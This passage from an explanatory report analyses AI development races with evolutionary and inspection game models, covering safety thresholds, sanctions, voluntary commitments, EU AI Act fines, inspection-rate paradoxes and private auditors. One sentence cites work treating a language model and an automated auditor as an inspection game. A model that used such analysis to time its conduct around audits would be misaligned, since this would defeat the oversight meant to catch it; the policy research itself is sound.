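For s = 1.5, this collective threshold is 33 per cent. Below it, developers in the model are better off as a group if they take the risk.

That conclusion depends on averaging the payoffs per round. Unsafe play raises the average by bringing the prize sooner, not by making it larger. Averaging makes sense if the winner can move straight on to another race. A developer that cared only about its total winnings would value half the prize the same whenever it arrived, and mutual safety would then be better at practically any risk. The 13 per cent threshold in the human experiment was based on total payoffs, and it was above zero only because the prize there was small enough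 for market income to matter.

The threshold also reflects only the developers' payoffs, because Han and colleagues define social welfare as the average payoff in the population of players. If a disaster harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the developer, mutual safety would become the better outcome at a risk of about 17 per cent.

### Which plan spreads

A plan that is best for developers as a group may still lose out to another. To find out which one wins, Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy the successful ones more often. They imagine a population of Z developers, usually 100, who race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its average payoff f₁ with another's, f₂, and adopts the other's plan with probability

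1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

The parameter β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs influence copying. At β = 0, the developer copies a plan with a probability of 50 per cent, whatever the payoffs. If the plan earns 10 more than the developer's own, the probability rises to about 52 per cent at β = 0.01 and 73 per cent at β = 0.1.

Copying alone eventually puts every developer on the same plan, and nothing changes after that. The model therefore adds rare experiments in which a developer switches to a random plan. The new plan either dies out or takes over the whole population, and its chance of taking over is called the fixation probability. If experiments are rare enough, the population is nearly always uniform and occasionally moves from one uniform state to another. The calculation gives the long-run share of time the population spends in each state. *Evolution of Coordination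 Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), which uses the same method, notes that the approximation also holds when experiments are somewhat more frequent.

Safe play has the advantage if a lone safe developer is more likely to take over an unsafe population than a lone unsafe developer is to take over a safe one. In a large population, this happens when R + S > T + P, in the letters used for the two-by-two games. Game theorists then call the safe plan risk-dominant. It is also the plan that earns more against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Keeping only the prize terms gives

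B/(2W) > (1 − d) × [sB/W + sB/(2W)], which simplifies to d > 1 − 1/(3s).

The 3 appears because the unsafe developer collects three half-prizes in these two encounters (two against a safe rival and one against an unsafe rival), while the safe developer collects one. For s = 1.5, this selection threshold is 78 per cent. Han and colleagues give the same two figures, 0.33 and 0.78. Both figures are limits for a very large prize, and the exact values with the payoffs in the table above are 33.8 and 77.5 per cent.

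The two thresholds divide risk levels into three zones. The table shows the payoffs for Always Safe and Always Unsafe at four of these levels.

| d | T | R | P | S | Game | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 121.9 | 51 | 61.6 | 0.6 | Deadlock | Innovation: unsafe play spreads and pays developers more |
| 0.6 | 61.0 | 51 | 30.8 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | Dilemma: unsafe play spreads, safety would pay more |
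| 0.7 | 45.7 | 51 | 23.1 | 0.6 | Stag hunt | Dilemma: unsafe play spreads, safety would pay more |
| 0.9 | 15.2 | 51 | 7.7 | 0.6 | Stag hunt | Compliance: safe play spreads and pays developers more |

A regulator could make the developers better off by changing their behaviour only in the dilemma zone. The game there is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of about 67 per cent and a stag hunt above that. At d = 0.7, a lone unsafe developer in a safe population earns 45.7 while the others earn about 51, and unsafe play earns more than safe play only once about a fifth of the population has adopted it. A safe population could therefore last a long time, even though the population is nearly always unsafe in the long-run calculation.

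One reason not to read the long-run frequencies as forecasts is that they can change sharply with a small change in d. With 100 developers and β = 0.01, the share of time spent in the unsafe state falls from 99 to 1 per cent as d rises from about 74 to about 82 per cent. A frequency of 60 per cent would mean that the population is unsafe for 60 per cent of a very long period. It can't be used as the chance that a named company will cut corners this year, because the model doesn't represent particular companies and its long-run result doesn't depend on where the population starts.

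The frequencies also depend on which plans the modeller allows. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han, describe a version with a fourth plan, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival. The most common plan in this version is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, the new plan at 60 per cent, and Conditionally Safe at 90 per cent. They treat this result as a qualitative benchmark for language models' behaviour and don't fit it to their data.

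### Long races

The thresholds change when the race is so long that the prize adds little to an average round, which happens beyond roughly 10,000 rounds for a prize of 10,000. The market payoffs of 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 then decide the outcome, and mutual safety is better when the risk d is above 50 per cent (1 > (1 − d) × 2).

Conditionally Safe was useless in the short race, but it is the strongest safe plan in the long one. An unsafe rival can exploit it for only one round out of thousands, and after that both earn the payoff for mutual unsafe play. Conditionally Safe has the advantage over Always Unsafe when 1 + 2 > (1 − d) × (2 + 2), which means d must be above 25 per cent. For Always Safe, which the rival exploits in every round, d must be above 64 per cent.

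When the risk of disaster is between 25 and 50 per cent, restraint spreads although two unsafe teams would earn more. Han and colleagues recommend promoting risk-taking in this range for long races. That recommendation depends on the payoff table letting a conditionally safe team keep its earnings when disaster strikes, even though the team plays Unsafe in almost every round against an unsafe rival. In a supplementary analysis, Han and colleagues let the disaster wipe out both teams' earnings. The threshold above which restraint spreads then rises from 25 to 50 per cent, and restraint no longer conflicts with higher payoffs.

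Monitoring also works differently in long races. In the full model, unsafe teams have a chance of being caught in each round and losing that round's market income. If that chance is one half, Always Safe has the advantage in a long race at every level of disaster risk. In a short race, the same monitoring has almost no effect, because a team that gets caught still wins the prize, even if it loses its market income for many rounds afterwards. To be effective in a short race, a penalty has to affect the prize or the speed of development.

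Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) conclude that a single rule for all AI races would work badly, and that the races due to finish soonest are the most urgent to regulate. A regulator would first have to know which races those are, and the original paper cites surveys in which experts disagreed widely about how long progress would take in different fields.

### Sanctions and rewards between developers

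Speed decides a short race, so *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies incentives that change developers' speed. It adds two types of developer to the model. A punisher plays Safe but slows down a rival after seeing it play Unsafe, for instance by reporting misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to collaborate. A rewarder speeds up a safe rival, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Both lose some of their own speed by doing this.

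Suppose a sanction takes one step per round from both sides. The punisher comes to a halt, and its unsafe rival slows from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. The rival still wins, but it needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about 51 per round to it instead of 150. If r is the number of rounds that the slowed rival needs, the punisher has the advantage when

d > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r).

In this example, the threshold falls from 78 to 60 per cent. If the sanction takes 1.5 steps or more from each side, it stops both for good and the threshold falls to 33 per cent, which covers the entire dilemma zone. Punishment can therefore reduce unsafe play even when it hurts the punisher as much as the target. Han and colleagues contrast this with ordinary social dilemmas, where punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the punisher far less than the target.

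The weaker sanction works only because a delayed prize is worth less per round. A developer that cares about finishing first, and much less about when it finishes, would lose little from a sanction that still leaves it in the lead.

Sanctions also don't remove unsafe play permanently. When everyone is safe, punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same as developers who follow Always Safe. Always Safe developers can therefore replace punishers by chance, after which unsafe developers can spread again.

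A sanction that slows the rival much more than the punisher causes a different problem. If punishing slows the punisher by 0.3 steps per round and the rival by 1, the punisher advances 0.7 steps per round and the rival 0.5, so the punisher wins the race. Punishing is then worthwhile even when the disaster risk is low, and safe play spreads into the innovation zone, where two unsafe developers would have earned more. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Their measure counts only the developers' payoffs, so some of this extra safety could be worth having if disasters also harm the public. They also acknowledge that a firm may slow its competitors for bad reasons, for example with a cyber-attack, but the model includes only sanctions by safe developers against unsafe ones.

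Rewards help only if they give the recipient more speed than they cost the giver. If g is the gain and k the cost, a rewarder has the advantage over an unsafe developer when

d > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s).

With a gain of 3 and a cost of 1.5, the threshold is 44 per cent. Rewarders are still rare, because a developer that follows Always Safe receives rewards without giving any. Rewarders mainly displace unsafe developers and then give way to Always Safe. Punishment reduces unsafe play in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards do, except when rewards are both costly and very effective.

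Rewards don't suppress risk-taking in the innovation zone, so Han and colleagues consider them the safer choice while the danger of a technology is unknown. They favour strong sanctions where the danger is known to be high, and give new aircraft and medical products as examples.

### Voluntary commitments

A regulator who follows that advice still has to estimate d, and may learn it only after the technology is in wide use. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that works without the estimate. Before the race, each developer can offer to play Safe throughout, and the commitment takes effect only if both offer it. Signing may carry a cost. A developer that signs and then plays Unsafe faces a sanction, but one that openly refuses to sign doesn't.

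The model has five plans (the names here are descriptive).

| Plan | Offers to commit | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher | Yes | Safe if both commit, otherwise Unsafe; punishes a partner that breaks the commitment |
| Signatory | Yes | Safe if both commit, otherwise Unsafe; never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always Unsafe |
| Open refuser | No | Always Unsafe |
| Safe refuser | No | Always Safe |

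In the simulations, open refusers dominate when the disaster risk is low, punishers when it is moderate, and safe refusers when it is high. Developers therefore take risks when doing so raises their collective payoff, and mostly play Safe otherwise.

A punisher that meets an open refuser knows before the first round that there will be no commitment, so both play Unsafe and earn the same. The two plans differ only in what each earns against itself. With the numbers used earlier, and ignoring the cost of signing, two punishers earn 51 each, while two open refusers earn 77 × (1 − d) each. The punisher therefore has the advantage once the risk d exceeds about 34 per cent, where mutual safety becomes the better outcome. Conditionally Safe failed in a short race because a developer using it learned its rival's intentions only after the first round, whereas a refusal to sign reveals them before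 the race starts.

Sanctions are still necessary because a developer who signs and then cheats takes the whole prize from an ordinary signatory. Against a punisher, a cheat is in the same position as an unsafe developer in the earlier paper, so a sanction that takes one step from each side gives the punisher an advantage only above 60 per cent. Han and colleagues find that cheats can persist when punishment is this inefficient, and that safety increases in the dilemma zone when punishing sets the punisher back less. They suggest that damaging a violator's public reputation could be an effective sanction.

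The results are similar if an institution outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations, punishes violators instead, slowing them down without any loss to the other developers. Without commitments, the institution has to punish all unsafe play, and over-regulation returns. Halving the sanction from 1 step to 0.5 reduces over-regulation but also makes the institution less effective in the dilemma zone. The model leaves out the institution's enforcement costs.

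Han and colleagues think legal contracts could make such commitments binding. But they assume that the partner or the institution sees every violation, and they measure success by the developers' own payoffs. A developer that openly refuses to commit goes unpunished, even if the people who would be harmed by a disaster it caused never agreed to the risk. If d were 25 per cent and the harm to outsiders equalled the developer's own loss, mutual safety would be the better outcome, but developers would still act unsafely under the voluntary scheme.

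### A frontier with few developers

A population of 100 developers who copy one another does not closely resemble frontier AI, where a handful of companies know their rivals and plan ahead. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) also reports that imitation leaves up to 38 per cent of changes in strategy in experiments unexplained, and that people often respond to what others do instead of how much they earn. The assumption that people copy success is easier to accept for large groups of users. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to 512 people choosing and instructing AI assistants.

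The nearest thing to a reply in *To regulate or not* is a set of robustness checks. The zones remain when Han and colleagues change the intensity of selection, and they also analyse races with more than two teams. With N teams in a short race, the collective threshold stays at 1 − 1/s, while the selection threshold becomes

d > 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For s = 1.5, this is 78 per cent with two teams, 88 per cent with three and 94 per cent with five. The dilemma zone grows because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team, which then wins. These checks vary the number of teams in each race, but the teams still come from a large population.

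The number of developers in the population matters too. If they race in pairs, the paper's fixation probabilities give a selection threshold of

d > 1 − (Z − 2)/[(3Z − 2)s].

The risk at which safe play takes hold is 78 per cent with 100 developers, 85 per cent with five and 90 per cent with three. In a small population, a lone unsafe developer noticeably lowers its rivals' average payoffs, because each of them often races against it. Since developers copy whoever is doing better, harming rivals helps a plan to spread even if it earns no more than before. If the leading AI companies judge themselves against each other in this way, the usual figure of 78 per cent is too low.

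Part of the analysis doesn't depend on developers imitating each other. The collective threshold compares two outcomes, and the selection threshold for two teams is also the risk level at which a calculating developer would choose Safe if it thought its rival equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe. A developer with more trust in its rival would choose Safe at a lower risk, down to about 67 per cent if it were certain its rival would choose Safe. The results for rewarders depend much more on imitation, because rewarders work by displacing unsafe developers and then disappearing. A few companies that plan ahead might never go through that sequence.

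## Developer and inspector: fines, detection and the incentive to violate

In the race models of Han and colleagues, a rival or an institution sees every violation, so all of them are sanctioned. A real regulator has to spend money looking for violations. Deterrence therefore depends on both the size of the fine and the chance of having to pay it, and that chance may itself depend on the size of the fine.

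### Deterrence when the chance of detection is fixed

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if the expected utility is higher than what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Let g be the gain from a violation, F the penalty, and p the detection probability, meaning here the chance that the authorities find the violation and punish it. If the offender keeps the gain in any case, a violation yields g − F with probability p and g otherwise, which averages g − pF. Complying yields 0. A developer that cares only about the average therefore complies when

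g ≤ pF.

This is the deterrence condition, which gives the penalty needed to stop a race. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7.2, 5, 4 and 1.8, a developer gains 2.2 by racing, whatever its rival does. If a regulator detects racing half the time, a penalty of 4.4 is enough to cancel that gain. If it detects racing one time in five, the penalty must be 11, which is more than the prize of 10.

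Only the product of p and F matters in this condition, so a 10 per cent chance of a fine of 100 deters as much as a 1 per cent chance of a fine of 1,000. The second policy is cheaper, because detection uses staff and money while a fine only transfers money. Becker concludes that if offenders cared only about averages, the best policy would be to push the probability towards zero and raise the fine to match. The rare, large fine would deter offenders more if they dislike risk and less if they enjoy it. People with judicial experience commonly say that the probability of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of the punishment, and Becker infers that, if this is true, most offenders enjoy risk.

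This policy has practical limits. Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict, and a company can't pay more than it owns. The law may also cap F, in which case p must stay above some minimum to deter violations.

### The European Union's fines for general-purpose models

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act caps the fines that the European Commission can impose on providers of general-purpose AI models at 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent cap applies to providers with turnover above €500 million.

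A hypothetical company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million. The deterrence condition gives the lowest detection probability at which the company would comply.

| Gain from the violation | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| €30 million | 5% |
| €60 million | 10% |
| €300 million | 50% |
| €600 million | 100% |
| More than €600 million | No probability is high enough |

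For a start-up with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. The start-up would profit from a violation worth €30 million even if it were certain to be fined the full amount.

The probabilities in the table assume that the Commission always imposes the maximum, but it has to take the gravity and duration of the violation into account. If the large company expected a fine of €120 million instead, it would need to see a 50 per cent chance of detection before giving up a gain of €60 million. Other consequences work in the opposite direction. Customers may leave, and the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, which would take away some of the gain. If detection wiped out the whole gain and the fine came on top, the company would comply when

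p ≥ g / (g + F).

A gain of €600 million would then need a detection probability of 50 per cent instead of 100.

The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, which is too recent for companies to estimate p from past cases.

A cap based on turnover also protects less well against the most profitable violations. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, use a fine that is a fixed multiple of the illegal profit, and the violator also loses the profit. If the fine is four times the profit, a 20 per cent chance of detection reduces the average gain from a violation of any size to zero. However, the regulator must know the profit to set this fine, and turnover is much easier to look up.

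### The inspector becomes a player

Becker's condition takes the detection probability as given. But an inspector chooses how often to inspect, and has less reason to inspect when most developers comply. Inspection games model this choice. Mathematicians developed them in the 1960s to study arms-control agreements, and later applied them to tax, auditing and pollution.

*Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the simplest version of this game. The developer chooses whether to violate or comply, and the inspector chooses whether to inspect. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice, and an inspection always uncovers any violation. The developer's payoff comes first in each cell.

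| | Inspector inspects | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer violates** | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| **Developer complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No cell is an equilibrium. If the developer violates and the inspector stays away, the inspector would rather inspect. Once the inspector inspects, the developer would rather comply. Inspecting a compliant developer is a waste, so the inspector would then rather stay away, and the developer would go back to violating.

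The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Let q be the probability of inspection. A violation yields −1 with probability q and 2 otherwise, which averages 2 − 3q, and compliance yields 0. The two payoffs are equal when q is 2/3. The developer would always comply if q were higher and always violate if it were lower.

Let v be the probability that the developer violates. Inspecting gives the inspector 1 if the developer violates and −1 if it complies, for an expected payoff of 2v − 1. Not inspecting gives an expected payoff of −2v. The two are equal when v is 1/4. In equilibrium, the inspector inspects two-thirds of the time and the developer violates a quarter of the time.

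Over 100 rounds, the developer commits 25 violations on average. The inspector catches about 17 of them, misses about 8, and carries out 50 inspections that find nothing. The developer's payoff averages 0 per round, the same as if it always complied, and the inspector's averages −1/2.

If an inspector faces many developers, the figure of 1/4 can mean that a quarter of them violate all the time while the rest comply, so no company has to choose at random. Kolokoltsov and colleagues study a large population of this kind, in which people copy those who are doing better, as developers do in the race models.

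### The paradox of penalties

Suppose a legislature doubles the violator's loss, so that a developer caught violating gets −2 instead of −1. Violating now yields 2 − 4q on average, and the developer is indifferent when q is 1/2. The inspection rate therefore falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The violation rate stays at 1/4 because it depends on the inspector's payoffs, which have not changed.

The political scientist George Tsebelis applied this argument to crime in 1989, and it became known as the paradox of penalties. One way to understand it is that the higher penalty discourages violations at first. With fewer violations to find, inspections are no longer worth their cost, so the inspector makes fewer of them and violating becomes attractive again. This process ends when developers violate as often as before and the inspector inspects less.

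In this example, the inspector now misses 12.5 violations in 100 rounds instead of about 8. Its average payoff is still −1/2, because the savings on inspections exactly offset the extra harm from missed violations. If the public suffers more from an undetected violation than the inspector does, the higher penalty leaves the public worse off.

The general formulas allow for inspections that sometimes fail. Let g be the developer's gain from an undetected violation, L its loss when the inspector catches it, and λ the chance that an inspection finds a violation. Let c be the cost of an inspection, and B how much better it is for the inspector to catch a violation than to miss it, before subtracting that cost. Then

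inspection rate = g / [λ(g + L)]

violation rate = c / (λB).

In the table, g = 2, L = 1, λ = 1, c = 1 and B = 4. The penalty L affects only the inspection rate, so to reduce violations a legislature would have to make inspections cheaper or more accurate, or increase the inspector's gain from catching a violation. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate to 1/8. If the cost stayed at 1 but inspections found only 80 per cent of violations, the inspection rate would rise to 83 per cent and the violation rate to 31 per cent.

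The same logic applies when the inspected party is software. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model a language model and an automated auditor this way in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, and conclude that stronger penalties can also reduce the incentive to audit.

### When a higher penalty does reduce violations

The paradox holds only under certain conditions, which AI regulation may not meet. One is that the inspector can cut inspections after the penalty rises. Suppose a fixed budget keeps the inspection rate at 60 per cent. If a developer loses 1 when caught, violating has an average payoff of 0.2, so the developer violates. If the loss rises to 2, the average payoff falls to −0.4 and the developer complies. Becker's condition applies again here, with the detection probability fixed by the budget.

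The penalty must also be large enough to deter a developer that expects an inspection every time. If inspections find only half of all violations, a violator certain of inspection still averages 0.5 in the original table. Violating is then dominant, so the developer always violates even though the inspector always inspects. If the violator's loss when caught rises from 1 to 3, its average under certain inspection falls to −0.5, a mixed equilibrium appears, and the violation rate drops from 100 to 50 per cent. The drop happens as the loss passes 2, and larger losses don't reduce violations further. A legislature that doesn't know how many violations its auditors miss can't tell whether its fines are above this threshold.

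Finally, the paradox requires that the penalty leave the inspector's payoffs unchanged. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' general version of the game, the inspector collects the fine, so a higher fine makes catching a violation more valuable to it. With an illegal profit of 2, an inspection cost of 1 and inspections that never fail, raising the fine from 1 to 2 lowers the violation rate from 1/3 to 1/4. The inspection rate still falls, from 2/3 to 1/2. The paradox therefore fits an agency whose fines go to the treasury better than one funded by the fines it collects.

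### Announcing the inspection rate

The paradox arises because the inspector won't inspect unless there are enough violations to find. A regulator could avoid this by committing to an inspection rate in advance. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2016) calls this arrangement inspector leadership. The inspector announces a probability, then decides when to inspect by using a roulette wheel or another device with odds that outsiders can verify. The developer knows the rate before choosing whether to comply.

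If the announced inspection rate is slightly above 2/3, the developer's average payoff from a violation in the original table is less than 0, so the developer always complies. The inspector visits only slightly more often than in the mixed equilibrium, but the violation rate drops from 25 per cent to zero.

Whether the inspector wants to make this commitment depends on how much it values catching a violation. In the original table, an inspector that commits to an inspection rate of 2/3 averages −2/3, because it keeps paying for inspections that find nothing. This is worse than the −1/2 it gets without a commitment. It would do better to announce a rate slightly below 2/3, since the developer would then always violate and the inspector would average about 0. This happens because the table gives the inspector 1 for catching a violator and only 0 when a developer complies without an inspection,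 which, taken literally, means that the inspector prefers a violation it catches to no violation at all.

Von Stengel makes the opposite assumption, standard in this literature, that even a caught violation is worse for the inspector than compliance, because it shows that the inspection regime has failed to deter. Suppose a catch prevents the harm but brings the inspector no credit, so the inspector's payoff is −1, the cost of the inspection. The outcomes are then as follows.

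| Arrangement | Violator's loss | Inspection rate | Violation rate | Inspector's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1 |
| No commitment | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Announced rate | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | −2/3 |
| Announced rate | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Inspection every time | 1 or 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Commitment now both ends violations and benefits the inspector. It also makes higher penalties useful again, because they let the inspector obtain full compliance with fewer inspections.

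It is hard for an agency to keep a commitment to an inspection rate. Once every developer complies, inspections find no violations, and whoever pays for them will want to cut them. Cuts would be harder if the law set the rate and outsiders could check the random draw used to choose inspections. If the agency only promises to inspect often, the original game still applies, because the agency remains free to inspect less.

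### Audits at fixed intervals

A law can also remove the regulator's choice by requiring an audit in every period. If the audits are accurate enough, the developer complies, but the regulator pays for an audit every time, when auditing two out of three periods would have been enough. Auditing less often saves money, but the developer can then adapt to the schedule.

Von Stengel analyses a game with more periods than inspections. The inspector finds a violation only by inspecting in the period when it happens, and the inspected party can count the inspections. Suppose a developer is audited in one quarter of each year, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain. In his solution, the audit falls in each of the first three quarters with a probability of 20 per cent and in the last with a probability of 40 per cent. If the inspector is committed to this schedule, the developer complies until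 the audit has taken place and violates in every quarter after that, for an average of 1.2 quarters a year.

If the audit always took place in the fourth quarter, the same developer could violate in the first three. An auditor who may return soon after a visit avoids part of this problem, because the developer never knows that the year's inspections are over.

A fixed inspection date weakens deterrence less if violations leave traces. A developer that skipped a required safety test in February will have no test results to show in December, unless it forges them. One that switched off a safeguard for a week may leave no record, unless the law requires it to keep logs. Scheduled audits are therefore suited to checking duties to test and document, while conduct that leaves no record calls for surprise visits.

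### Paying inspectors for what they find

Under the formula for the violation rate, rewarding inspectors for catches should reduce violations. If the payoff for catching a violation rises from 1 to 3, B rises from 4 to 6. The violation rate falls from 1/4 to 1/6, and the inspection rate stays at 2/3. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls this pattern the strategic incentive effect. When both sides try to outsmart each other, changing one side's incentives alters only the other side's behaviour.

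A bonus for catches has a cost that follows from the previous calculations. It makes the inspector value violations, so an inspector on a bonus has less reason to commit to a rate that would end them. It may also tempt the inspector to report violations that never happened, and the table has no cell for a false accusation. Suppose an inspection wrongly penalizes a complying developer with probability α, at the same loss L. The inspection rate at which the developer is indifferent becomes

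g / [λ(g + L) − αL].

With α at 20 per cent, the inspection rate in the original table rises from 67 to 71 per cent. False accusations make compliance less attractive, so the inspector has to inspect more often to achieve the same deterrence.

### What people do in the laboratory

Field studies of crime rates have had mixed results, so they don't settle whether the paradox is real. Some found less crime where punishment was higher, but Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, notes that many did not, and offers the inspection game as an explanation. Laboratory experiments can better isolate the effect of punishment, because the experimenter sets every payoff and changes only the penalty.

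*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports two experiments at the University of Leipzig with 196 participants and 5,880 decisions. Participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and half became inspectors, keeping these roles for 30 rounds. In each round, the computer put them into new groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. Each potential thief could steal from the other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. Each inspector was assigned one potential thief and could pay 5 points to check whether that person had stolen, receiving 10 points for finding a theft.

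The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points for fifteen rounds and 25 points for the other fifteen. The first experiment started with the low penalty and the second with the high one. In equilibrium, the theft rate is the inspection cost divided by the reward, which is 5/10 at both penalties. The inspection rate is the gain from theft divided by the penalty, so it falls from 5/6 at the low penalty to 5/25 at the high one. The table compares these predictions with the observed theft and inspection rates, shown as the range that covers the middle half of the rounds in each experiment.

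| | Low penalty (6) | High penalty (25) |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, predicted | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, first experiment | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, second experiment | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, predicted | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, first experiment | 48–56% | 31–40% |
| Inspection, second experiment | 54–64% | 42–56% |

In *Crime and Punishment. Experimental Evidence on the Inspection Game*, Rauhut (2006) estimates that the higher penalty reduced theft by 21 percentage points and inspection by 15 on average. The equilibrium predicts no change in theft and a 63-point fall in inspection. Inspectors did relax when the penalty rose, as the paradox predicts, but far too little to cancel its deterrent effect on theft.

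The potential thieves responded sensibly to the inspection rates they faced. With the low penalty and an inspection rate of about 55 per cent, a theft earned 1.7 points on average (5 − 0.55 × 6). With the high penalty and an inspection rate of about 40 per cent, it lost 5 points (5 − 0.4 × 25). Theft was more common with the low penalty, but in both cases many people chose the option that earned less on average.

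Rauhut and Junker attribute the results to limits on people's reasoning. They simulated agents who learn from experience, and without any errors the agents' behaviour swung around the equilibrium rates. The simulations didn't reproduce the data when random errors affected only the agents' estimates of how often the other side would steal or inspect, but they did, at both penalties, when the agents' whole decision was about half random. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational, which reverses the usual view that it works on rational criminals.

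That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. Rauhut and Junker acknowledge that the kind of error they chose drives the simulated results. Errors of the second kind pull every rate towards 50 per cent, and most observed rates were already not far from that. The inspectors also had little money at stake. According to Rauhut's account of the design, a point was worth 10 cents to a potential thief and 2 cents to an inspector, so an inspection cost about 10 cents. People may not bother to adjust carefully over such sums. Behaviour was also still changing. In the sessions that began with the low penalty, the theft rate rose by about 19 percentage points over fifteen rounds.

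The design held the inspectors' reward constant, so it could not show whether higher rewards reduce theft. Rauhut still called high incentives for inspectors the efficient policy, and listed testing them in an experiment as the next step. Experiments with a workplace version of the game suggest another option, because rewards worked better than sanctions when employers could reward or punish employees without inspecting them first.

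Large fines can also weaken deterrence after the inspection is over. In *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel, 2014), some participants judged others on uncertain evidence. The judges were less likely to punish when the fine was high and the evidence was unclear, and they worried far more about punishing the innocent than about letting the guilty go. This matches Becker's remark about reluctant judges and juries. This reluctance matters for AI because evidence that a developer neglected safety may often be open to dispute.

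The participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums, and they differed from AI companies and regulators. Companies employ lawyers to estimate the risk of enforcement, and agencies review their inspection budgets every year, so both may come closer to the equilibrium than the students did. If they do, higher fines would deter violations less than they did in Leipzig.

### The numbers a regulator of AI would need

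To apply the formulas, a regulator would need to know g, λ, c, B and the loss it can impose. It can look up the maximum fine in the law, but the other figures are much harder to find.

The gain from a violation depends on what customers would otherwise have done. Suppose the invented company with a turnover of €20 billion skips a safety evaluation and releases a model a month early. If its customers would have waited, it only receives income sooner. If they would have signed long contracts with a rival, it may have gained hundreds of millions of euros. The gain also depends on whether rivals comply. In the earlier game of chicken, a developer gained 1.4 by racing when its rival showed restraint and lost 0.1 by racing when its rival also raced. A regulator that estimates the gain from one company's accounts will miss the effect of rivals' choices, and companies have little reason to reveal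 the true figure.

The detection probability, p, is the product of several rates. If the regulator inspects half of all developers, an inspection finds 60 per cent of violations, and half of the findings lead to a fine, then p is 15 per cent, and the maximum fine of €600 million deters only violations worth less than €90 million. The inspection rate is the easiest of the three to know, because the regulator sets it. The share of violations that an audit misses is the hardest, because missed violations go unrecorded. A regulator could estimate it by giving auditors systems with planted faults. Spending more on audits raises detection, but Kolokoltsov and Yang assume that each extra unit of resources adds less than the one before.

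Violations are also hard to measure when there are few developers. In the inspection game, the inspector reacts to the violation rate, which it can learn from experience with thousands of taxpayers or passengers. If each of five frontier developers independently has a 25 per cent chance of violating, a perfect inspection of all five has a 24 per cent chance of finding nothing. An inspector that took this as proof of compliance would wrongly cut its inspections.

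The regulator's own payoffs are the least certain input, and they alone determine the violation rate in the mixed equilibrium. An agency that is blamed for every AI accident has a large benefit B from catching a violation, so the equilibrium violation rate is low. An agency that fears being accused of holding back a national industry may gain little from catching a violation, or may even be worse off. If B falls below c/λ, the regulator stops inspecting and developers always violate, however high the fine. Private auditors have different payoffs again, because the company they audit may be paying them.

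## Private auditors, users and minimum safety standards

An agency that gains little from catching violators will rarely inspect, even if developers face higher fines. A government could instead hand inspections to private firms and decide what those firms earn. In the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019, the government sets safety targets and licenses private auditors, and every AI company must hire one to show that it meets the targets. Competition for business is meant to lead auditors to find better ways to test AI systems.

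### Two ways to pay an auditor

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, ask which payments would get auditors to audit properly. In their model, an auditor can invest in skilled staff and testing tools or stay idle. In their main example, investing costs 1 and gives the auditor a 60 per cent chance of catching an unsafe company, while an idle auditor spends nothing and catches nobody. Two AI companies see whether the auditor has invested, then choose between Safe and Unsafe in the short race from the models of Han and colleagues. A company that gets caught has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

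With a 60 per cent risk of disaster, and leaving out market income, a company's payoffs per round are about as follows.

| Auditor | Company's action | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Idle | Unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| Has invested | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| Has invested | Unsafe | 44 | 25 |

The 44 comes from two cases. The unsafe company escapes detection 40 per cent of the time, and then has a 40 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and keeping a prize worth 150 per round, which adds 24. The auditor catches it the other 60 per cent of the time, and it then still has a one-in-three chance of winning a prize worth 100, which adds 20.

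A company's best plan is to play safe only when its auditor has invested, because safe play is dominant in that case and unsafe play is dominant when the auditor is idle.

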